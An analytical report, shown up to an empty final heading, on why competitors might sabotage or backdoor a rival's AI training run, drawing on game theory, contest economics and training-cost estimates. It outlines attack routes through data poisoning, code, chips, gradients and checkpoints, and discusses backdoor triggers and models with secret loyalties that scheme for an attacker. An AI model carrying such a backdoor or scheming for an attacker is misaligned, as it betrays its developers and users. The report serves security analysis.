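# Incentives to Sabotage or Backdoor a Rival's AI Training, and the Security They Call For

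## How a large model is trained and what an attacker could change

Sabotage of AI training means deliberately making a rival's model worse, or delaying it, by interfering with the computation that produces it. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally but adds hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Both attacks are possible because a leading model is produced by one long computation, the training run, which occupies a large cluster of linked chips for weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, so a developer cannot casually repeat the run to check that it gives the same result.

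### One training run from start to finish

A large language model is a neural network, and numbers called weights set the strength of each connection in it. Training is a search for good values for these weights. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published an unusually full record of this process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), including the logs, the data and the rules its engineers followed when something broke. The largest of the team's six models has about 379 billion weights.

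Developers first collect text, remove duplicates, filter out unwanted material and set the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other content. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model then learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The K2 flagship was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

Pre-training repeats one small cycle. The flagship's cluster took a batch of about 34 million tokens and divided it among its machines. Each machine predicted the next token throughout its share and compared the predictions with the real text, which gave the loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were. It then computed the gradient: for every weight, how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The machines combined their gradients, adjusted the weights and took the next batch.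 The flagship went through this cycle 450,000 times. In its simplest form the adjustment is

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from n machines and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Real systems also take account of past gradients, but they still combine the results of all the machines.

Every machine's result goes into weights that every machine then uses. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes the danger of a Byzantine worker, a machine in a shared computation that may send arbitrary or malicious results, and notes that even one puts the correctness of the model at risk. Although each machine has only a 1/n share in the formula's average, one machine can shift that average by any amount, because a plain average does not limit the size of the numbers sent. The K2 Team, like most developers, capped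 the overall size of the gradient. This limits how far one bad step can go, but the step may still go in the wrong direction.

The hardware is just as tightly coupled. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup Inc., 2026) describes a Korean cluster of 504 chips in 63 servers. The eight chips in each server exchange data over short, very fast links, and the servers exchange gradients over a separate high-speed network. A second network is used for reading data and saving files, and a third carries management traffic. Because the servers synchronise at every step, one slow server holds up all the others. Slow servers are also harder to find than failed ones, since they may raise no error code. Lablup's operators noticed theirs only by comparing speeds between sessions.

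The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) says a checkpoint contains everything the run needs to resume, including the weights, the internal state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights) and the step number. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps and uploaded copies to storage outside the cluster. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) records that an error in saving spoiled the checkpoint at step 3,009 of a 120-billion-weight model's training, so the engineers had to continue from step 2,909.

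Engineers follow the run on the loss curve, a plot of the loss against the number of steps. In a healthy run, the loss falls steeply at first and then slowly, with occasional spikes. The K2 Team's monitor checked the recent loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high. In 40 cases during the flagship's pre-training, the run had to go back further than the latest checkpoint. In one of them, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and replays kept failing at almost the same step until the run went back to a checkpoint 3,500 steps earlier. The team reports no attacker in any of these cases. An attacker didn't cause the 419 unexpected interruptions Meta had in 54 days of training its 2024 model Llama 3 either, about one every three hours. A saboteur who only wanted to cause restarts would be adding to interruptions that already happen without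 an attack.

The loss curve can expose problems in training. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), two early spikes led engineers to faulty stretches of data, some of them a single repeated token. But in the same run, a component of the loss shifted after a move between clusters because of how the software calculated it, with no change in the model. Performance can also drop without a spike in the loss, as it did during one later stage of training a smaller K2 model, when scores on two standard tests fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points, then recovered by the next evaluation.

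Post-training follows pre-training and refines the model for particular uses through worked examples and rewards for good answers. The K2 Team added a stage between the two, with more carefully chosen data and longer documents. Post-training needs far less computation than pre-training but much more human labour. For the K2 flagship it took 13.3 days, during which the team trained five specialist versions and merged their weights into one model, a step that took a few minutes.

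Nobody can replay an ordinary training run exactly. Chips round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers changes the last digits, and different hardware adds in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who has the full data and recipe will still end up with slightly different weights. A mismatch is therefore not proof of tampering, and undeclared data or a backdoor could go unnoticed.

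### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms to information into those affecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its glossary entry *information security*. Confidentiality means keeping to authorised limits on access and disclosure, and a thief who copies a checkpoint out of a training cluster breaches it. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and someone who secretly edits the training data breaches it. Availability means timely and reliable access, which a developer loses when the storage network goes down and thousands of chips sit idle.

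Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability get very unequal attention. The research organisation RAND has already produced a threat model and a set of defences for the confidentiality of model weights, with security levels graded by the strength of the attacker, but integrity has no comparable framework. Companies already have reason enough to protect availability, they say, because they lose revenue and customers during outages.

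The point about integrity is sound, but the point about availability applies better to a finished product than to a training run. When a chatbot goes down, its users complain within minutes. A training run has no users yet, so losing a week affects only the budget and schedule, and it may be hard to tell bad luck from interference. The developer certainly wants to resume the run, but it has less reason to find out who stopped it.

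### What an attacker may want besides theft

Apart from theft, an attacker may want to delay a rival's model, weaken it, or plant a backdoor in it.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity in two. Model sabotage, in their usage, degrades what a model can do: the attacker makes it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less reliable, or more expensive to run. Model subversion puts malicious behaviour into the model so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. They distinguish three grades of it:

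- Systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government. Evaluators can find this by asking enough political questions, so Banerjee and Aarne worry about it least.
- Basic backdoors, in which a trigger (a phrase, or signs that the model is working in a particular organisation's code) sets off the bad behaviour.
- Sophisticated secret loyalties, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the ability for this but may acquire it in the near future.

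The distinction between sabotage and subversion is useful because it roughly matches how easily a developer can find the damage. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively straightforward to detect, since a weaker model scores worse on tests. How far that holds for small losses of accuracy has to be measured. Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on the subject, explains that a backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. It gives the example of a security system that learns from poisoned data to let through any network traffic carrying the attacker's hidden mark.

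Banerjee and Aarne exclude from their scope attacks that put bugs or inefficiencies into training systems to slow development, though they call such attacks quite plausible, especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China. Their term "model sabotage" is therefore narrower than sabotage in the ordinary sense, which includes delay.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's own classification (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), draws the lines differently. It lists data poisoning (placing material in training data to change what the model learns) under both availability and integrity violations, and backdoor poisoning under integrity. Presumably a model too inaccurate to use counts as unavailable, even if the machines never stopped. "Availability" there therefore covers ruined models, whereas this report uses the term for idle machines.

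Baruch and colleagues recognised only two aims, preventing a model from learning properly and planting a backdoor. They found the first "not very interesting" because the attacker gains no future benefit from it and the victim will notice and respond. That seems right for an attacker who hopes to exploit the finished model, but not for a competitor, who gains time if the victim notices, throws away the damaged work and starts again from an old checkpoint.

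### Where each result could start

The table sets out, in general terms, how interference at each point in the process could lead to each result.

| Point of interference | Late model | Weaker model | Model with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing or unreadable files hold up the run | Poisoned or poor material teaches the wrong things | Poisoned examples tie a trigger to a behaviour |
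| Code | Bugs and inefficiencies waste computing time | Faulty calculations or data filters | Hidden changes to the data or to the training goal |
| Chips | Failed or slow machines stall the rest | Wrong results that raise no error | Corrupted machines send tailored results |
| Network | Slow or broken links stall the rest | Altered gradients | Altered gradients, tailored to a trigger |
| Checkpoints | Loss of recent copies forces a longer step back | A damaged copy takes the place of a good one | A separately trained copy takes the place of a good one |
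| Power | An outage stops the run | No direct route | No direct route |

These routes require very different levels of access. Data is the most open to outsiders, because developers take much of their pre-training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Banerjee and Aarne regard data poisoning as the main route for both sabotage and subversion, though they call the outsider's version "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot know whether the material will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider. But an insider can study the filters beforehand, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly. A compromised model could also pass its faults on to its successor by writing some of the successor's training text. The K2 Team generated roughly 10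 trillion tokens of machine-written text for pre-training.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct tampering with the weights, because crude changes push the loss up sharply and developers can compare the result with saved checkpoints and their recorded losses. This argument is less convincing for subtle changes, since test scores in the K2 run could drop and recover without any visible change in the loss curve. They do take seriously the case in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one, since the replacement can be healthy in every other respect.

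Planting a backdoor through chips or network links is harder, because the attacker has to alter what the machines send, or change it in transit, precisely enough to teach the model one hidden behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. Baruch and colleagues did this on small image-recognition models, so the attack is possible, but their result is little guide to how hard it would be on a cluster of thousands of chips. Deliberate interference could also be hard to tell from silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result without raising an error.

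An attacker who changed the code could probably affect more of the training than one who changed anything else. Code controls which data the model sees, how the machines combine their gradients and what the monitors display. The K2 Team used a single codebase for pre-training, the middle stage and part of post-training. That was a sensible engineering choice, but it would also let one malicious change affect all three.

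A power cut can only delay a model. When the power returns, engineers restart from the last sound checkpoint and lose the training done since then, perhaps a few hundred steps. If the attacker can also tamper with the checkpoints, the loss becomes much larger and depends on the age of the newest copy the attacker couldn't reach.

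## What a competitor gains when a rival's model gets worse

When two companies sell to the same customers, each gains if the other's product is worse or late, even if it cannot use the damaged model itself. Baruch and colleagues overlook this gain when they object that merely spoiling a model brings the attacker no later benefit and alerts the victim. A victim that notices the damage may also never find out who caused it.

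The objection therefore fails where payoffs are relative, meaning a developer's reward depends partly on how its model compares with its rivals' models. Sources disagree about how far this is true of AI. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest, in which whoever reaches key capabilities first takes a disproportionate share of the rewards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that developers were yet in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do). Its evidence is that governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between leading laboratories, and many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download them.

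That evidence counts against the extreme view, but payoffs can be relative without a race to general intelligence, as when two firms bid for one contract. The point about open weights matters more here, because a developer that builds on a rival's published model loses something when that model gets worse. Real payoffs are probably a mixture, in which a developer wants a good model for itself and worse ones for its rivals.

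### A game between two competitors

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, put this mixture into a formula. They studied federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together. Each keeps its data private and sends only updates to a central server, which combines them and returns the result. The reward of each player is

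reward = (average error of the other players) − λ × (the player's own error)

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the player cares about its own model compared with damaging the others. At λ = 1 in a game of two, only the gap between the models counts. At a high λ, the player mostly wants a good model.

The simplest version of the game has a single round, and the "model" is an estimate of an average. Suppose two companies want to know how much a typical customer spends, and the true answer is 100. Company A's customers average 101 and company B's average 99. If both report honestly, the server averages the two figures and returns 100. If A adds 2 to its figure and reports 103, the server returns 101. A knows it raised the result by 1, so it subtracts 1 and still gets 100, while B is left with 101. In the game, A picks the distortion at random, so B can't learn to subtract it too.

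Dorner and colleagues derive the expected squared error for any number of players. If two players, A and B, would each have an error of 1 using only their own data, honest sharing halves both errors to 0.5. If A instead adds random noise with a variance of 4 (typically about 2 in either direction) to what it shares, it can subtract the noise privately and keep its error of 0.5. If B trusts the server, half the noise ends up in its estimate, which adds 4/4 = 1 to its error and brings it to 1.5, higher than if B had used only its own data.

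B can protect itself by averaging the server's answer with its own data. If it chooses the best weights, its error is

(1 + v) / (2 + v)

where v is the variance of A's noise. At v = 4 this gives 5/6, or about 0.83, with two thirds of the weight on B's own data. Caution makes up much of the loss, but B is still worse off than under honest sharing. The table adds the rewards for λ = 2, where each company cares twice as much about its own error as about the other's.

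| What the companies do | A's error | B's error | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A adds noise, B trusts the server | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| A adds noise, B is cautious | 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.17 | −1.17 |
| Both add noise, both are cautious | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Both add ever more noise | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A gains by adding noise to what it shares, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Yet both end up worse off than if they had shared honestly. Raising λ, which measures how much a company cares about its own model relative to its rival's, doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because A's own error doesn't depend on the noise A adds. A company that cared a hundred times more about its own model than about its rival's would still cheat.

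In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no such equilibrium in which all the players' distortions are finite. As long as the others give the server any weight, a player gains by distorting its report a little more. In the limit, every player ignores the server and returns to an error of 1, the same as without collaboration.

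Collaboration keeps part of its value if something limits the noise, such as the fear of sending a figure that looks absurd. Every player then adds as much noise as the limit allows. With ten players and noise capped at a variance of 4, the same formulas give each player an error of about 0.36, compared with 0.1 if everyone is honest and 1 if each works alone.

Participants can easily subtract their own noise in one round, but training takes many rounds, and a distortion in an early one affects everything that follows. *FedThief* (2025) points out that sabotaging a shared model often degrades the saboteur's own copy too, so it studies "self-centered" participants, who send wrong values to the server and recompute the right ones for themselves. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) tested a similar idea where participants exchange models directly, without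 a server. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 30% of the participants behaved selfishly, and their final models were at least 11% more accurate than those of the honest ones. So participants can also gain a private advantage over many rounds, at least with small models.

### Making honesty pay

Dorner and colleagues propose a fine. The server measures how far each player's report lies from the average of all reports, charges in proportion to the square of that distance, and shares the money out among the other players. When everyone is honest, each player's payments and receipts cancel out on average. For N players, honesty becomes an equilibrium once the rate of the fine exceeds

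1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

which is 1/3 for three players and 1/15 for five. For two players the denominator is zero, and no fine is large enough. Two reports always lie equally far from their own average, so the server can see that they disagree but can't tell which company cheated, and the fines cancel. The remedy is thus missing in the case where rivalry is most direct.

They also tested the fine on two real learning tasks, recognising handwritten characters and judging the sentiment of tweets. Each of the 3,597 people who had supplied handwriting became a player. At each of 10,650 steps, the server averaged updates from three randomly chosen players, and a third of all players added noise. Without noise, the models were 86% accurate on handwriting and 68% accurate on tweets. The noise raised the loss, which increased the cheating players' reward when there was no fine. With a large enough fine,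 players did best on both tasks by adding almost no noise.

Honest players paid little in fines, even at four times the rate that deterred strong noise on the handwriting task. Nine in ten of them paid less than 0.006 on average, while the noise would have raised the loss by 0.042. Replacing the average with the median, a common defence because it ignores extreme values, didn't remove the incentive to sabotage, since players could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. The experiments show that fines can discourage vandalism, but they didn't measure how good a private model the vandal could have kept, because the reward counted only the damage to the shared model and the fines.

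When payments aren't possible, the server can punish a suspicious player by returning a noisier estimate. Dorner and colleagues later found a gap in their proof for this version while using a language model to restate the paper's results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A player who ignores the server's estimate can add unlimited noise without being hurt by the penalty. The corrected theorem therefore assumes that every player relies on the server at least a little, which is reasonable for a partner in joint training but false for an outsider who only wants the model to fail.

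### From a partner to an intruder

The discussion so far concerns joint training, in which the attacker is an invited participant. A leading developer usually trains on its own cluster and doesn't ask competitors for updates. A competitor would first have to break in, which takes money and skill and is a crime in most countries. It would also gain nothing from the rival's data, and the attack would not make its own model better or worse.

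The reward formula still applies to such an intruder, but the prediction of unlimited sabotage doesn't, because it assumed that cheating costs nothing. The fines don't apply either, since the owner of a private cluster can't make an intruder join a payment scheme. The intruder's own error is effectively fixed, so the attack is worthwhile if the damage to the rival is worth more than the break-in costs. λ now matters, because a company that puts most of its weight on the quality of its own model will usually find a better use for the money.

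### What contest theory predicts

Economists have studied the same choice for decades, mostly among employees. In their terms a contest is any situation in which people spend resources they can't recover in order to win a prize, such as a promotion, a patent or an election. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, a smaller gap between high and low pay reduces the uncooperative behaviour that hurts the firm. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey the work that followed. In their model a contestant's expected payoff is

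loser's prize + (chance of winning × prize gap) − cost of effort and sabotage

where the prize gap is the difference between winning and losing. The cost includes carrying out the sabotage, hiding it and any punishment. A contestant adds sabotage up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in through a better chance of winning.

A wider prize gap should therefore produce more sabotage, and laboratory experiments have found that it does. Sabotage also increased in Spanish football when a win began to earn three points instead of two. Teams committed more fouls, and teams in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off. In AI, the incentive depends on how much more the leader earns than the runner-up. If the second-best model sells nearly as well as the best, there is little reason for sabotage, however large the market is.

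Contestants can also be expected to sabotage the strongest rival, because weakening someone who was going to lose anyway doesn't help them come first. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter found this pattern at the world judo championships, where lower-ranked fighters used more illegal blocking moves and used them mostly against higher-ranked opponents. In 2009 a rule change let each fighter commit one such offence without a penalty. Amegashie (2013), in an overview also called *Sabotage in Contests*, reports that offences then rose considerably in a data set of 1,422 fights, as predicted for a lower penalty.

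Close contests produce more sabotage than one-sided ones. In British horse racing, jockeys interfere with each other more often in handicap races, where the best horses carry extra weight to even up the chances. A developer two years behind the leader therefore has less to gain from setting the leader back a few weeks than one two months behind.

There are exceptions. In some models of knockout contests, the strongest contestant is the only saboteur because it has the most to gain from choosing its next opponent. In contests between teams, a saboteur can gain by targeting the weakest member. If a training run depends on every part of the process, an attacker might likewise do the most harm by targeting a neglected supplier or a small support team.

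The evidence supports the direction of these effects much better than their size. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies outside sport, because people who commit sabotage rarely leave a record of it. A foul in football is quick, public and lightly punished, so its frequency is a poor guide to how often a company would break into a competitor's computers. In one business example from the 1890s, John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, paid salesmen to follow his rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed.

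Most of the remedies in this literature need an organiser who can narrow the gap between prizes, separate the contestants or disqualify cheats, and the AI market has none. Secrecy about progress is one remedy that a developer could adopt alone. In experiments with contests over several rounds, contestants who couldn't see the intermediate standings no longer knew whom to attack, and they worked harder in the early rounds. A developer that doesn't announce which training run is its most promising similarly makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target.

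### Why more rivals mean less sabotage

A company that improves its own model gains on every competitor. If it damages one competitor's model instead, it gains only on that competitor, and all the others also gain on the victim without taking part in the attack. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that sabotage is therefore a "small number" phenomenon, to be expected when there are few contestants.

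In this example, equally strong contestants compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The table compares what a contestant gains by eliminating one rival with what it would gain by doubling its own strength instead.

| Contestants | Attacker's chance before | Attacker's chance after | Attacker's gain | Gain of all bystanders together | Gain from doubling own strength |
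|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 5 | 15 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 8.2 |

An attack that cost 10 would be profitable with two or three contestants but would lose money with five. With ten, the attacker takes all the risk and keeps about a ninth of the benefit. The victim's other rivals share the rest without taking any risk, so each contestant would prefer that another carry out the attack.

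But the gain from sabotage depends more on how many rivals are close to the top than on how many companies are in the market. Suppose two leaders each have a 45% chance of winning and eight small firms share the remaining 10%. If one leader knocks out the other, its chance rises to about 82%, a gain of 37 percentage points. A small firm that knocked out a leader would gain about 1 point. At the frontier of AI, few companies are close to the top.

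The argument also assumes that each attack hits one victim. Harbring and Irlenbusch ran an experiment in which sabotage reduced every opponent's output, and the number of contestants made no difference. Poisoned text on the public web or a fault in widely used training software could similarly harm many developers together. Such an attack could also harm the attacker, but someone who planted the material knows what to filter out, much as company A knew how much noise to subtract.

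### Making a rival's work more expensive

A competitor can also gain without winning any contest outright. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, noted that a firm that sells below cost to drive others out loses money at once and hopes to recover it later. A firm that raises its rivals' production costs can profit immediately, because the rivals sell less and it can then raise its price or take their customers. The rivals needn't leave the market, and the firm doesn't need more money than they have.

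The model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Raising the small firms' costs is profitable for the dominant firm if, at its current output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, and total demand and the small firms' supply respond equally strongly to price. If the small firms' cost of producing one more unit rises by 3 dollars, the price in the model rises by 1 dollar. The strategy is then profitable if it adds less than 1 dollar to the dominant firm's own cost per unit.

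That price rise comes from an increase in the cost of producing one more unit, but training an AI model is mostly a fixed cost. If sabotage forces a developer to repeat a month of training, answering one more question costs it no more than before, so it has no direct reason to raise its prices. The attacker gains if the rival releases its model late, gives up the project, or has too little money left for the next model. Sabotage that makes the finished model more expensive to run fits the theory much more closely, because the rival then pays more for every answer.

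Most of the methods that Salop and Scheffman list, such as heavy advertising, lobbying for costly regulations and exclusive deals with distributors, are at least sometimes legal. An AI company can likewise outbid its rivals for chips or researchers. This is a good reason to doubt that established companies will break into each other's clusters, because they can often do similar damage at much less risk.

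### When an attack pays

Chowdhury and Gürtler compare policies that raise the cost of sabotage with Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the expected benefit against the expected punishment. For an attack on a training run, the comparison is

p × G > c + q × F

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the attacker's gain if it does, c is the cost of the attack, q is the chance that the victim or the authorities identify the attacker, and F is the penalty. F includes fines and prison, but also lost customers and retaliation. An attack pays when the left side is larger.

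G is what the attacker gains, which may be far less than the victim loses. In the table for five equal contestants, the victim loses 20 and the attacker gains 5. With three contestants, the attacker gains 16.7. If the attack costs 2 and has a 50% chance of success, and the attacker faces a 10% chance of identification and a penalty of 50, the left side is 8.3 and the right side is 7, so the attack is just profitable. With five contestants, the left side falls to 2.5 and the attack is unprofitable. Raising the chance of identification to 15% in the contest of three also makes the attack unprofitable, because the right side rises to 9.5.

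A positive result doesn't mean that a company would attack, since it might earn more by spending the same money on its own model. The condition also treats a small chance of ruin like any other expected loss, and the owners of a valuable company have reason to be more cautious. But it does distinguish noticing the damage from identifying the attacker, which Baruch and colleagues treated as one when they said that the victim would notice. A developer that notices the damage early reduces p or G, because it loses less work. It raises q only if it can also find out who was responsible. Amegashie reports that participants in laboratory contests sabotaged each other less when the experimenters revealed who had done it.

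## What a training run is worth and what a delay costs

The value of a leading AI model can mean the computing cost of its final training run, the research spending that led up to it, the revenue the model earns, or the value of being ahead of competitors. These amounts can differ by a factor of ten or more. An attacker can destroy computing work directly, but a competitor mainly wants the lead, and no company reports what a lead is worth.

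### The final run and the research behind it

The final run is the one that produces the released model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $500 million on all its final runs of 2024 together, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the money and computing power behind AI. Where they know only the number of arithmetic operations in a run, they convert it into money:

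cost = operations ÷ (operations one chip completes in an hour) × price of one chip for an hour

Chips run well below their top speed in practice, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of it for pre-training, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chip that Denain and Wu assume runs at 25% of its top speed and costs $2 an hour, that training would take 74 million chip-hours and cost about $150 million. Across their full ranges for speed and price, the cost would be between $80 million and $370 million. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure "Speculative", along with its figure for xAI's Grok 4, which is more than seven times as large.

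No reliable public estimate appears to exist of what it cost to train the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 without a figure for training compute, and has figures for only some of that year's open-weight models.

The long-term trend is clearer. In a 2024 study of 45 leading models, Epoch AI found that the cost of a final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, counting energy and wear on the hardware instead of the cost of renting it. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or only about a doubling each year. But this slowdown may not be real, because the chart can rise only when someone estimates the cost of a new record run.

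Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research computing. At OpenAI, they accounted for 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Denain and Wu estimate 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if one family of models is excluded. The rest pays for experiments, machine-written training data and models that are never released.

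Research mostly produces knowledge of what works, and a developer that loses its final run still has that knowledge, which limits what an attacker can destroy. That knowledge also gives competitors a reason to copy instead of sabotage. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. They mention a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. An attacker already inside a training cluster would probably gain more by stealing the training recipe than by spoiling the run.

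### How fast the stakes have grown

Anthropic's IPO filings give the best recent view of a leading developer's accounts. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports the early revenue figures from the filings, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports the half-year figures, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports the latest quarter. The other computing figures come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

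| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | nearly $10 billion |

Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion on serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic has not published how much of that went to final training runs, but if they took a tenth, as at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $600 million in six months.

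The revenue comes from all of Anthropic's models, old and new, so it can't be credited to a single training run. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss, which Financial Express puts at $567 million. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. A fast-growing company's run rate exceeds its actual revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate reached $9 billion in 2025, when its actual revenue was $4.59 billion.

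The supply of chips and buildings has also grown. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Those companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power.

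### How long a lead lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for a model's general capability. GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

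Companies can hold a lead for longer than the seven-week median, which describes individual models. A developer that replaces its own leading model with a better one stays ahead, as OpenAI did when o3-pro followed o3 in Epoch AI's list of record scores.

The leads are also narrow. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals a little over seven weeks of progress. A lead that small is also within the uncertainty of a single score. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 161, with a range from 158 to 169.

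Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. Gaining 8 points at 14 points a year would take nearly seven months, so the lag depends on how one measures it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier, with roughly a seventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. In tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

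A six-week delay could thus erase a developer's lead over its closest competitor but still leave the developer well ahead of models that anyone can download. Its customers would be more likely to switch to another leading company than to a free model.

### A six-week delay, worked through

Suppose an attacker damages a training run on 100,000 chips, about 6% of OpenAI's estimated total, and the engineers notice after five weeks. They stop the cluster for a week to find and remove the cause. Then they return to a checkpoint from before the attack and repeat the five weeks of training, so the model is six weeks late. The table uses the range of prices that Denain and Wu assume.

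| Loss | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week of idle chips | 16.8 million | $25 million | $34 million | $50 million |
| Five weeks of repeated training | 84 million | $126 million | $168 million | $252 million |
| Total | 100.8 million | $151 million | $202 million | $302 million |

The five spoiled weeks don't appear separately, because counting both them and the weeks that replace them would double the loss.

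Whole sites cost much more. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the upfront cost spread evenly over five years, six weeks cost about $1 billion, including running costs. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX rents out capacity in two of its data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month, which is about $1.7 billion for six weeks. But a developer uses such sites for many things at once, and a damaged training run wouldn't stop all of them.

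The lost lead is harder to price. At 14 points a year, six weeks are worth 1.6 points on the Epoch index. If the new model would add $10 billion a year to the developer's revenue, a six-week delay loses $1.15 billion in sales. Anthropic's run rate grew by about $10 billion in October 2026, from $71 billion to $81 billion, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that margin, the lost profit is about $760 million. Adding the $202 million of computing brings the developer's loss to about $960 million.

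The assumed $10 billion a year matters more than anything in the table and is also the least certain figure. If the model added only $1 billion a year, the lost profit would fall to $76 million, and the computing would become the larger loss. Some customers might also wait for the model, which would reduce the developer's loss.

### What keeps the loss down

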